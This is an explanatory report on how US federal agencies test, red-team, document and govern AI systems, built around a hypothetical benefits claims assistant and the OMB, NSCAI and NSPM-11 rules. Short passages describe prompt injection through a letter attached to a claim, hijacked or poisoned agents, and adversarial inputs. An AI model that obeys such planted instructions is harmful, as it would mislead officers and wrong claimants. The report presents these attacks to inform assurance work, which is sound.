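# AI assurance in US federal agencies: testing, red teaming, documentation and limits on failure

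## What justified confidence means

AI assurance means gathering grounds for believing that an AI system will do what an organisation needs without unacceptable harm. In US federal agencies, it includes testing a system, deliberately attacking it to expose weaknesses (red teaming), recording the results, and building the system so that a failure does limited damage. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, national security professionals, business executives and academics, devoted a chapter to the subject in its final report, delivered to the president and Congress in March 2021. The commission advised agencies to develop and field AI with "justified confidence", a phrase it borrowed from an engineering standard.

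A hypothetical federal benefits agency wants a claims assistant, software that summarises each application, including its medical letters and pay records, and recommends whether a claims officer should approve the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence. The vendor's demonstration goes well and the officers like the tool, but the head of the agency still has to decide whether there is good reason to rely on it.

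### Assurance, claims and trust

The standard is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization publishes with two other standards bodies. The NSCAI quoted the 2019 edition, which a revised edition replaced in December 2025. The final draft of the revision, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved".

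Assurance therefore always concerns a specific claim, so saying only that "the assistant is assured" is incomplete. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a defined property of the system. It specifies the limits within which the property must stay, how much uncertainty is tolerable, and how long and under what conditions the claim applies. Evidence (test results, inspections, simulations, audits) supports the claim only through an argument that explains why the evidence is relevant. For example, the agency might test its assistant on claims filed in 2024 and argue that it will do equally well in 2026. Even if every test result is correct, the argument may fail because it assumes that claims filed in 2026 will resemble those from 2024. An assurance case is the document that sets out such an argument with its evidence.

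Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for confidence must be. A modest test record may be enough if officers read every page of a file and use the assistant's summary only to find their way around. The same record would be weak support for letting the assistant's recommendation decide the claim. The standard doesn't specify how much testing a given degree of dependence requires. It also excludes from its scope how to measure particular properties and how to assure services that someone operates on an ongoing basis. The exclusion of ongoing services is a real gap for an agency that rents a model from a vendor. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, Chapter 7 of the NSCAI's final report, likewise leaves it to leaders to judge how much confidence is enough in the circumstances.

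People can trust a tool without any grounds. An officer may trust the assistant because it writes fluently, though fluency has no bearing on whether it extracts the right figure from a pay record. Another officer may see one bad error and then ignore a tool that is usually right. The NSCAI warned of both over-trust and under-trust.

According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), aircrews start out trusting a new aircraft because military testers have built up a record over 70 years. AI has no comparable record, so the committee expected users to build confidence gradually from direct evidence and to keep adjusting it as the task and the system's performance change.

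The committee also recommended a framework by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Tate defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and avoids undesirable behaviour when used correctly, and that the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. It is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. An untested claims assistant might be trustworthy, but nobody would yet have good reason to rely on it. If officers approve its recommendations without reading them, the system is less trustworthy by Tate's definition, however accurate the software is.

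### What the NSCAI recommended

The NSCAI grouped its Chapter 7 recommendations into five areas. Under "robust and reliable AI", the commissioners wrote that classification systems produce false positives and false negatives, are vulnerable to attack, can show unwanted bias, and often fail near the limits of what they do well. For the claims assistant, flagging an honest claim as suspicious is a false positive, and passing a fraudulent one is a false negative. The commissioners asked for more funding for research on security, robustness and ways to explain a model's output. They also called for system designs that limit the consequences of failure.

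The next area was human-AI teaming. A person working with a machine needs enough information to notice a mistake but not so much that it overwhelms them, and the two need a workable way to pass control between them. The commissioners wanted national security laboratories to study these problems through continuous experiments on real users. For the benefits agency, this means measuring the officers and the assistant together, because a score for the software alone leaves out the officers' part in deciding claims.

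The third area was testing and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. The NSCAI judged the methods for older systems insufficient and called for "an entirely new type of TEVV". It asked the Department of Defense to make testing continuous, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to provide and regularly update standards, performance metrics and tools. NIST was still building such tools five years later. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Testing models on data that developers have not seen is fairer, but the benefits agency cannot tell from a model's grade how its own assistant will handle its claims.

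The commissioners found that in 2021 only the Department of Defense had a dedicated lead for responsible AI. In other national security agencies, people typically did the job voluntarily and part-time. The commissioners recommended a full-time senior official in each department or agency critical to national security, and a standing group of experts to advise these officials. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets AI policy for most federal agencies, has since required Chief AI Officers well beyond national security. Agencies had also complained that they could not see into their AI systems, while vendors wanted to know what auditors would require. To improve accountability, the NSCAI proposed audits, reviews of the riskiest systems, channels for staff to raise concerns, and appeals for people affected by an AI system's actions.

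All of this was nonbinding advice, addressed mainly to national security agencies. A benefits office can use it too, because the underlying definition is general.

The NSCAI's Chapter 1, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, separately proposes a "National AI Assurance Framework". It uses "AI assurance" in a narrower sense, to mean the science of defending AI applications against attack. The commissioners wanted every government agency to apply a common threat framework covering how an adversary could attack its key AI systems and how analysts should detect an attack, respond to it and repair the damage. They also called for dedicated red teams to try to break systems and make them violate rules for appropriate behaviour. Because few people have the skills, they suggested that the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence consider government-wide red-teaming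 communities to serve many projects.

The NSCAI cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and an estimate that less than 1 percent of AI research funding went to security. The survey is small and both figures predate the NSCAI's report, so they describe the problem around 2020 and are weak evidence about agencies now. Assurance that a system can resist attack is also different from assurance that it works correctly in ordinary use, since a claims assistant could resist every attack and still misread honest paperwork.

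### Why ordinary software tests fall short

In ordinary software, a programmer turns a rule into code. If the law sets an income limit of $2,000 a month, the code compares each income with 2,000, and a tester tries 1,999, 2,000 and 2,001. The developers of a learned system instead choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and supply examples. An algorithm then changes the parameters step by step so that the function makes fewer errors on those examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and a tester cannot find it by inspecting the parameters. The NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) drew the same contrast between programmed rules and learned parameters.

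Testers usually hold some examples back from training and count the system's errors on them. The share it gets wrong is a fair estimate of its error rate on further cases from the same source, but that estimate leaves out much of what an agency needs to know.

A full specification rarely exists. The agency can specify an income limit, but it cannot write a complete rule for a fair summary of a medical file. Suppose every statement in the claims assistant's summary is accurate, but the summary omits the one sentence where the doctor doubts the diagnosis. The summary would pass a test that checks each statement against the file, and an officer would then decide the claim based on a misleading account.

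The limits of a learned system's competence are also hard to know in advance. In another invented failure, the assistant confuses pay records when a claimant has worked for two employers with nearly identical names. Its overall accuracy is 97 percent, but nobody thought to measure its accuracy on such claims separately, so the agency discovers the weakness from appeals. The NSCAI acknowledged that people and ordinary programs have limits too, but there is less science to explain why, when and how AI systems fail.

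Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance on material unlike the training data. The National Academies committee said that models in use are certain to meet conditions their training data did not represent, and gave the example of an image model that mislabels an object absent from its training data. A good test score can hide this weakness. Suppose the claims assistant was trained almost entirely on typed forms, and is right on 98 percent of those but only 60 percent of handwritten ones. On a test set with 5 percent handwritten forms, it scores 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60, or about 96 percent. If an online portal then closes and the share of handwritten forms rises to 40 percent, accuracy drops to about 83 percent with no change to the software.

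An adversary can make a system fail more often by choosing its inputs. Researchers designed a sweater whose multicoloured pattern makes object-recognition software miss the person wearing it. The pattern works in controlled settings but generally fails against real surveillance, so it is weak evidence of danger in practice. It does show why an average score is the wrong measure of security, because an attacker searches for the rare input that makes the system fail and then uses it repeatedly.

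Ordinary testing is still useful. The assistant's login page and database need the same checks as any other software, and many conventional programs also have incomplete specifications. But in the Air Force's traditional sequence, developmental testing finishes before operational testing begins. The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence fails for AI, because developers must retrain models as conditions change and test each new version under both old and new conditions.

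### Language models and agents

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers train it to do this on a very large body of writing, and usually train it further to follow instructions. Because users can type anything, testers can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Many models also choose among likely words partly at random, so the same question may get different answers. A fluent answer may also be false. The model receives instructions and source material as one stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places instructions in a document, such as a letter attached to a claim, and the model follows them as though the agency had written them.

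An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. Typically, a language model receives a goal and proposes an action, and ordinary software carries it out. The result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. The claims assistant would become an agent if the agency let it request records, send letters or change a claim's status. Errors accumulate over many steps. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 98 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 82 percent of the time. Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, attributes slow adoption in government to legitimate security concerns, including unpredictable behaviour, poisoned models and hijacked agents. This concession carries some weight because he writes for an advocacy group that wants faster adoption.

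### The NIST framework and the order of work

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and divided it into four functions. *Govern* means maintaining a culture of risk management and making people responsible for it. *Map* means establishing the context in which a system will work and the risks that come with it. For the claims assistant, that includes who applies, in what languages, and how a wrong refusal would harm them. *Measure* means assessing, analysing and tracking those risks, and *manage* means ranking them by likely impact and acting on them. NIST explains that governing applies across the organisation, while the other functions can apply to a particular system at a particular stage. It cautions in *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the actions under these functions are neither a checklist nor necessarily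 a sequence.

Version 1.0 of the framework was also still under revision in mid-2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to preserve the framework's core structure, while officials prepared changes to fit the administration's AI agenda. An agency can organise its work around the four functions in the meantime, but they don't specify how accurate a claims assistant has to be.

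The benefits agency needs an order of work as well. A bad result at any point may send it back to an earlier task, but a sensible order is this:

1. Find out which rules apply to the agency and to this use of AI.
2. State a claim about the assistant that a test could prove wrong.
3. Test the claim on files like those the officers handle, using testers with enough independence to report bad news.
4. Have a red team attack the assistant.
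5. Record the evidence, including what the vendor has disclosed about the model.
6. Limit what a wrong recommendation or a successful attack can do.
7. Decide whether to deploy the assistant, monitor it in use, and withdraw it if the evidence no longer supports the claim.

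## Which rules apply to which agency, and who follows them

Before anyone tests the claims assistant, the benefits agency has to find out which federal rules cover it and whether it counts as risky under them. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) covers most civilian uses of AI. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 and a set of defense and intelligence policies cover national security systems. Which rules apply depends on the system rather than the agency, so a single department may have to follow both sets.

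### Which memorandum covers the system

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) directs all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators, to adopt AI faster while keeping safeguards on the uses that could do the most harm. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the memorandum, which officials usually call M-25-21. It replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The legal definition of an agency excludes the Federal Election Commission, the Government Accountability Office, the governments of the District of Columbia and the US territories, and government-owned sites run by contractors, including laboratories.

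M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems. By statute, these include systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons, and systems that hold classified information, but generally not routine business systems for payroll or personnel. M-25-21 would therefore normally cover a Pentagon tool for sorting job applications, but not the Pentagon's targeting software. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards for risky uses even on their ordinary systems, though OMB encourages them to follow those safeguards. Intelligence agencies and the Defense Department also don't have to publish inventories of their AI uses.

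OMB also excludes some activities, such as basic research, the development of AI standards for general use, and an agency's examination of a company's AI during an enforcement action against that company. OMB takes its definition of AI from the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. It interprets the definition to include even the simplest learned systems, but not software that follows only rules written by people. M-25-21 therefore covers the claims assistant but not a program that compares an income with a legal limit.

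On 29 September 2026 the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, so officials looking for newer rules may need to search for the new term too. According to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, the new term covers the same systems for now, and agencies need not reissue older documents. M-25-21 remains in force with its wording unchanged.

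### When a use counts as high-impact

OMB reserves its safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to employment, housing, credit and government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as classified information. Because OMB wrote "a" principal basis rather than "the", a use can qualify even if the official also relied on something else. Human sign-off does not determine whether a use is high-impact.

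The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, robots and vehicles whose movements could seriously injure people, and decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal. The claims assistant's work closely matches another category, which covers applications for critical federal benefits, continued eligibility for them, and fraud detection.

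The presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision in one of those categories, so an agency can rebut it by showing that the AI plays a smaller part. To do so, an appropriate official must explain the determination in writing to the Chief AI Officer, who may overrule it at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and its reasons, as far as the law allows.

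In the same memorandum, Vought recognises that AI can create risk even when it "merely informs" a decision. OMB therefore accepts that some uses can create risk without triggering its safeguards, and much of the argument over M-25-21 is about those uses. The claims assistant, as planned, is easy to classify as high-impact because it recommends approval or refusal, and busy officers will often act on the recommendation. If the agency limited it to finding the page where a pay record appears, the case for calling it high-impact would be much weaker.

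### What a high-impact use requires

For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the outcomes expected in real use. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code, model or data may query the service and study its answers, or send test data to the vendor and collect the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and keep it current. The assessment sets out the purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in development reviews it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
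3. Monitor the system for harm to its performance and security, including harm from changes in the system, its data or its surroundings.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it, using material specific to that system.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm.
6. Give people whom an AI-enabled decision affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An existing appeals process will do.
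7. Offer users and the public a way to comment on the system, where appropriate, and take the comments into account.

The list sets no minimum level of performance. Agencies must plan to suspend high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but OMB lets them set that level. If the claims assistant misread one handwritten form in three, the agency would have to decide whether that was tolerable. Phrases such as "when appropriate" and "where practicable" give agencies further discretion. That flexibility makes sense for rules that have to cover both colonoscopy software and benefit claims, but it also means two agencies can comply with very different amounts of evidence.

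OMB can ask for the documentation in periodic reviews or at any other time. Claimants cannot demand it under M-25-21, which governs only how agencies behave and creates no rights for the public. A claimant who loses benefits because of a bad recommendation has to rely on other law.

Much of this predates the current administration. M-24-10 had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which M-25-21 merged into one with different criteria. Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says OMB kept a significant number of the earlier practices. He points out in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that agencies had therefore been working on them since March 2024, a year before M-25-21.

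### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. People who may encounter the AI should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of users or months. The benefits agency could use this exemption to try the assistant in one office for three months, but it would have difficulty describing a two-year trial in every office as limited.

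The Chief AI Officer may also waive one or more practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, from a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. Saving money or time is not a listed ground. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency then publishes a summary. These requirements constrain the officer's use of waivers, but the officer is also responsible for promoting AI across the agency.

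An agency must safely discontinue high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, unless a waiver or pilot exemption applies. OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document compliance.

### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop, a trade publication on federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor reported that it had implemented every practice and had paused or discontinued uses that did not comply. The department's new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

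The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had by far the larger task. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, some of which help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, so they no longer needed to comply. A department with many medical uses could therefore complete the paperwork, but the completed fields are the VA's own statements and don't show how good its testing was.

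A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring protocols as still in development and showed no completed independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeals process for two high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not yet met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use.

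Other agencies reclassified some high-impact AI uses as not high-impact, which exempts them from the required practices. EPA did this with an AI-powered records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. A general office assistant may well belong in the lower category, since few decisions depend on it, but the written reasons for a change made around a compliance deadline are worth checking. Energy did not answer FedScoop's request for comment.

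The Energy Department also had one of the few waivers. Its Chief AI Officer waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the department had classified the tool as not high-impact and M-25-21 requires no waiver for such tools. The entry suggests that even agencies trying to record their compliance were sometimes unsure how the categories related to each other.

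When FedScoop published its article, the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither responded to it nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. The department was using Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph a person and check the face against a database. The public record did not show whether the department had applied the safeguards to the app.

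### What the 2025 inventory counts

Congress wrote the AI inventory requirement into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70 percent more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The total includes pilots, uses not yet deployed, and retired uses, which make up about 9 percent. It excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so it is a poor measure of government AI as a whole. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began reporting research projects.

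Agencies marked 12 percent of the uses as high-impact, compared with about 16 percent that they had marked as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. But the number of marked uses rose, from about 340 of roughly 2,100 to about 430 of 3,600. The share fell partly because NASA's research entries enlarged the total, so the decline does not prove that the new definition excluded risky systems.

Agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then ruled them out. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the inventory, found that many agencies justified these exclusions by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She considers the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision when a system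 combines software with human judgment. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

Friedler's test would be easier to apply, but it would cover far more software. A search tool that helps a claims officer find a regulation is part of the process in some sense, and having to follow seven minimum practices to use it would be a heavy burden. OMB's narrower test avoids that burden but requires officials to judge how much influence the AI has, which they find difficult.

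### The hiring memo and independent review

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, tried to settle the question for hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) argued that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. He concedes that human oversight alone does not create an exemption. He argues that the official's own review justifies the decision, so the decision no longer rests on the AI output.

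Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal" and applies it fairly strictly. When software summarises a résumé against the minimum qualifications, the official must have access to the underlying documents and reach a decision that those documents support. The official should come to the same result from the source material alone. Regardless of the written procedure, the use is high-impact if officials in practice approve AI outputs without reviewing the record, or if their reasons for rejecting someone merely restate the software's. A score that no one can trace to the agency's published criteria and the applicant's answers will probably also count as a principal basis, even if an official certifies it.

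Kupor concludes from these conditions that drafting job announcements, summarising applications and checking files before an offer are generally not high-impact. By his analysis, agencies may even use AI to rank candidates without following the minimum practices if an official can check how it derived each score. OPM consulted OMB on these views, but they are not OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails where they conflict with it. Laws on veterans' preference, disability and privacy apply regardless.

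In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM defends the memo by arguing that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. It puts the average time to hire at 87 days, against a government target of 80. Slow hiring hurts applicants and understaffed offices, but the average does not show how many days AI would save or whether the minimum practices held agencies back.

Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the result. He told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026) that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still not be labelled high-impact because it doesn't make the decision. His main example was software that assesses and summarises candidates and makes recommendations about them. He also stressed that the label only requires sensible safeguards and does not forbid a tool's use.

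The disagreement is about whether officials who use the assistant still review each case independently. Suppose a claims officer decides 12 cases a day unaided and 30 with the assistant. If she reads every file in full, checks the law and reaches her own conclusion, Kupor's argument holds, but she will probably not get through 30 cases. If she does, she is probably relying on the summary to judge what matters. Any omission from the summary would then shape her decision, even though she could cite accurate evidence from the file for every reason she gave. Larger time savings therefore make it harder to believe that the review is independent.

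Testing, monitoring and operator training would help show whether officers really review cases independently, but M-25-21 no longer requires them once an agency declares a use not high-impact. Kupor partly closes this gap. He expects agencies to check accuracy through sampling, and his model wording would reopen a determination if an audit showed that the review was not working. However, he offers that wording as a convenience, not a requirement. A careful agency would collect evidence about its reviewers before claiming the exemption. The benefits agency, whose assistant recommends outcomes in a category that OMB names, would do better to accept the high-impact label and follow the practices.

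### NSPM-11 and national security systems

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which governs AI in the "national security enterprise". That phrase covers the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or otherwise serves a national security role. A civilian department with a classified system is covered for that system, but a benefits agency without one is not. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25, and its accompanying guidance.

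The policy has four pillars, including adoption, adaptation and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Adaptation means choosing commercial or open-source products from several suppliers and building in-house only where security or the mission requires it. Under accountability, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and the policy prohibits AI that censors free speech, embeds ideological bias or carries out unlawful surveillance.

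The assurance pillar requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it. Agencies must also test, evaluate, validate and verify systems to assure their confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability.

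Agencies must also meet a contractual requirement. They must make sure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially change a mission-critical system without the government's knowledge and approval. A model that a vendor can switch off is a hazard to a commander in the middle of an operation. The requirement also reduces a vendor's power to restrict how the government uses its product.

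NSPM-11 contains no counterpart to OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, its impact assessment or its right of appeal. Instead, the president ordered further documents. Besides a classified annex, due within 90 days, the main items on assurance were:

| Deadline | Document or plan | Responsible officials |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | An update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, with annual reviews | Secretary of War |
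| 3 September 2026 | A policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB's director |
| 3 September 2026 | A plan for secure computing facilities and an AI test range | The president's science adviser and OMB's director |
| 3 October 2026 | A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
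| 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Secretary of War, through the NSA's director, and Director of National Intelligence |

The governance policy is the first to look for, because the president wants it to be consistent with M-25-21 as far as is appropriate. It could extend impact assessments and similar duties to national security systems, or leave most of them out. White House officials review the strategy and test methods before publication, and some of the methods may be classified, so the public may never see the full standard.

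### Testing rules in the Defense Department

M-25-21 refers officials with national security systems to the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles and Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version of the directive says that weapon systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Congressional Research Service, quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Officials should confirm which version of the directive is in force before relying on it. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap and argues for updating the definitions instead of starting again.

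A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 has more practical detail, but it covers software that developers write with AI, a narrower subject than testing AI-enabled weapons or decision tools. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and give it the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. A human must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. Developers remain accountable for the code whatever tool produced it.

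Who tests autonomous systems is changing along with the rules. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan to establish a combatant command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one new office is expected to lead development testing and a joint task force to handle operational testing. In Congress, section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would create a similar command and give it authority over operational tests, so it would test systems that it also wanted to field. Only the Senate's version contained the provision, so it was still a proposal.

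### The argument over speed

The administration's case for NSPM-11 starts with the harm caused by delay. The president blames earlier rules for slowing adoption and creating dependence on single vendors while rivals fielded their own systems. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that demand for AI in the national security agencies is surging. AP reports that AI can shorten the time needed to find and strike a target and can take over routine maintenance and supply work. When staff cannot use a better tool, people are still exposed to the errors of the old method. Assurance rules that count only the new tool's errors will therefore be biased against adopting it.

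Critics doubt that the safeguards will keep up. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while it speeds deployment. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, interprets the memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has also voiced concern. He can imagine AI choosing targets, but he said that people must have confidence that it will deliver violence only where they intend.

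The dispute also involves the companies that supply the models. Anthropic, an AI developer, wanted its contract to bar the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and in the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. According to AP, the company sued after Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using its chatbot and Hegseth sought to label it a supply chain risk. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

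NSPM-11 requires testing, human correction and lawful use, so its text doesn't support the charge that it has no guardrails. The timetable is a better reason to criticize it. Agencies were to make frontier models available without delay from June, but the officials responsible had until October just to submit standard methods for testing them. In the meantime, each agency had to decide for itself how much evidence was enough.

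## Stating a testable claim and how much testing supports it

OMB requires the benefits agency to test its claims assistant before deployment but lets the agency decide how good the results must be. Under the agency's plan, the assistant will read 200,000 claim files a year, flag missing evidence and draft recommendations, and a claims officer will decide each case. The vendor's statement that the assistant "works" doesn't help because no test could prove it wrong. The agency has to define a failure and decide how many it could tolerate before it can work out how many files to test.

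### From "it works" to a claim

The agency might write, "On English-language claim files that arrive in 2027, the assistant makes a serious error in fewer than 1 file in 1,000," and add that it will accept the claim only if a test supports it with 95 percent confidence. This wording settles questions that people would otherwise argue about after seeing the results. For example, it makes clear that the agency would need separate evidence before using the assistant on files in Spanish.

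A serious error is a recommendation that does not follow from the file and the law, or a failure by the assistant to notice a gap in the evidence the decision depends on. Two experienced officers read the whole file before seeing the draft, then judge whether the draft contains a serious error. A third officer settles disagreements. An assistant that makes some mistake in 2 percent of its summaries could still satisfy the claim if hardly any of those mistakes affect the recommendation.

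The definition must also cover unnecessary requests for evidence. Otherwise the assistant could catch every gap by asking every claimant for more documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, describes a similar choice in hiring software in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One employer may care most about not overlooking strong candidates, and another about screening out weak ones.

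Some serious errors do more harm than others. A wrong refusal can leave someone without income, while a needless request for a pay record causes a delay of a few weeks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that standard accuracy scores count every failure equally, so a system whose rare failures are disastrous can score as well as one whose failures are harmless. The agency could therefore make a stricter claim about wrong refusals alone.

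At 1 error in 1,000, about 200 of the year's 200,000 drafts would contain a serious error. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often officers make such errors without the assistant, so the agency should measure the officers' error rate on the same files. The claim covers only the drafts, so the agency needs a separate claim about the decisions officers make with the assistant.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) describes a four-stage method for designing a set of tests around an organisation's own objectives. The method can help an agency organise its measurements, but the agency must still choose the acceptable error rate.

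### Building an assurance case

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, proposed a way to organise claims and evidence for the Defense Department. They work at the department's AI office, the MITRE Corporation and Johns Hopkins University. Their top-level claim is that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones and support each with an assurance case.

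The process has three phases. To prepare, developers document the system, its users, its scope and its foreseeable misuse, then define the claims and the kinds of evidence that would support them. They also agree who will review the case. To establish assurance, they test the system, analyse the results, fix problems and check the fixes, then submit the case for review and acceptance. After deployment, they maintain assurance by monitoring and reassessing the system.

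The main advantage of this approach is that it combines work that offices usually do separately. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a security team that looks for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither may notice that a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously. A shared argument would make this gap easier to see, and offices could reuse one another's evidence instead of repeating tests. Kapusta and colleagues expect this to speed up deployment but report no trial measuring whether it does. They leave test methods, acceptable risk and individual roles to the organisation, and acknowledge that practical use will require more detail.

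The benefits agency can apply the same approach on a small scale. It starts with the claim that officers can use the assistant on English-language files without unacceptable risk, and asks what would have to be true for that claim to hold. For each answer it records the evidence, the assumption that makes the evidence relevant, and the best reason to doubt it. A first version might look like this, with invented evidence:

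| Claim | Evidence | Assumption in the argument | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 contains a serious error | No serious error in 2,995 files chosen at random from the past year | Next year's files will resemble last year's | A change in the law may bring in new kinds of claim |
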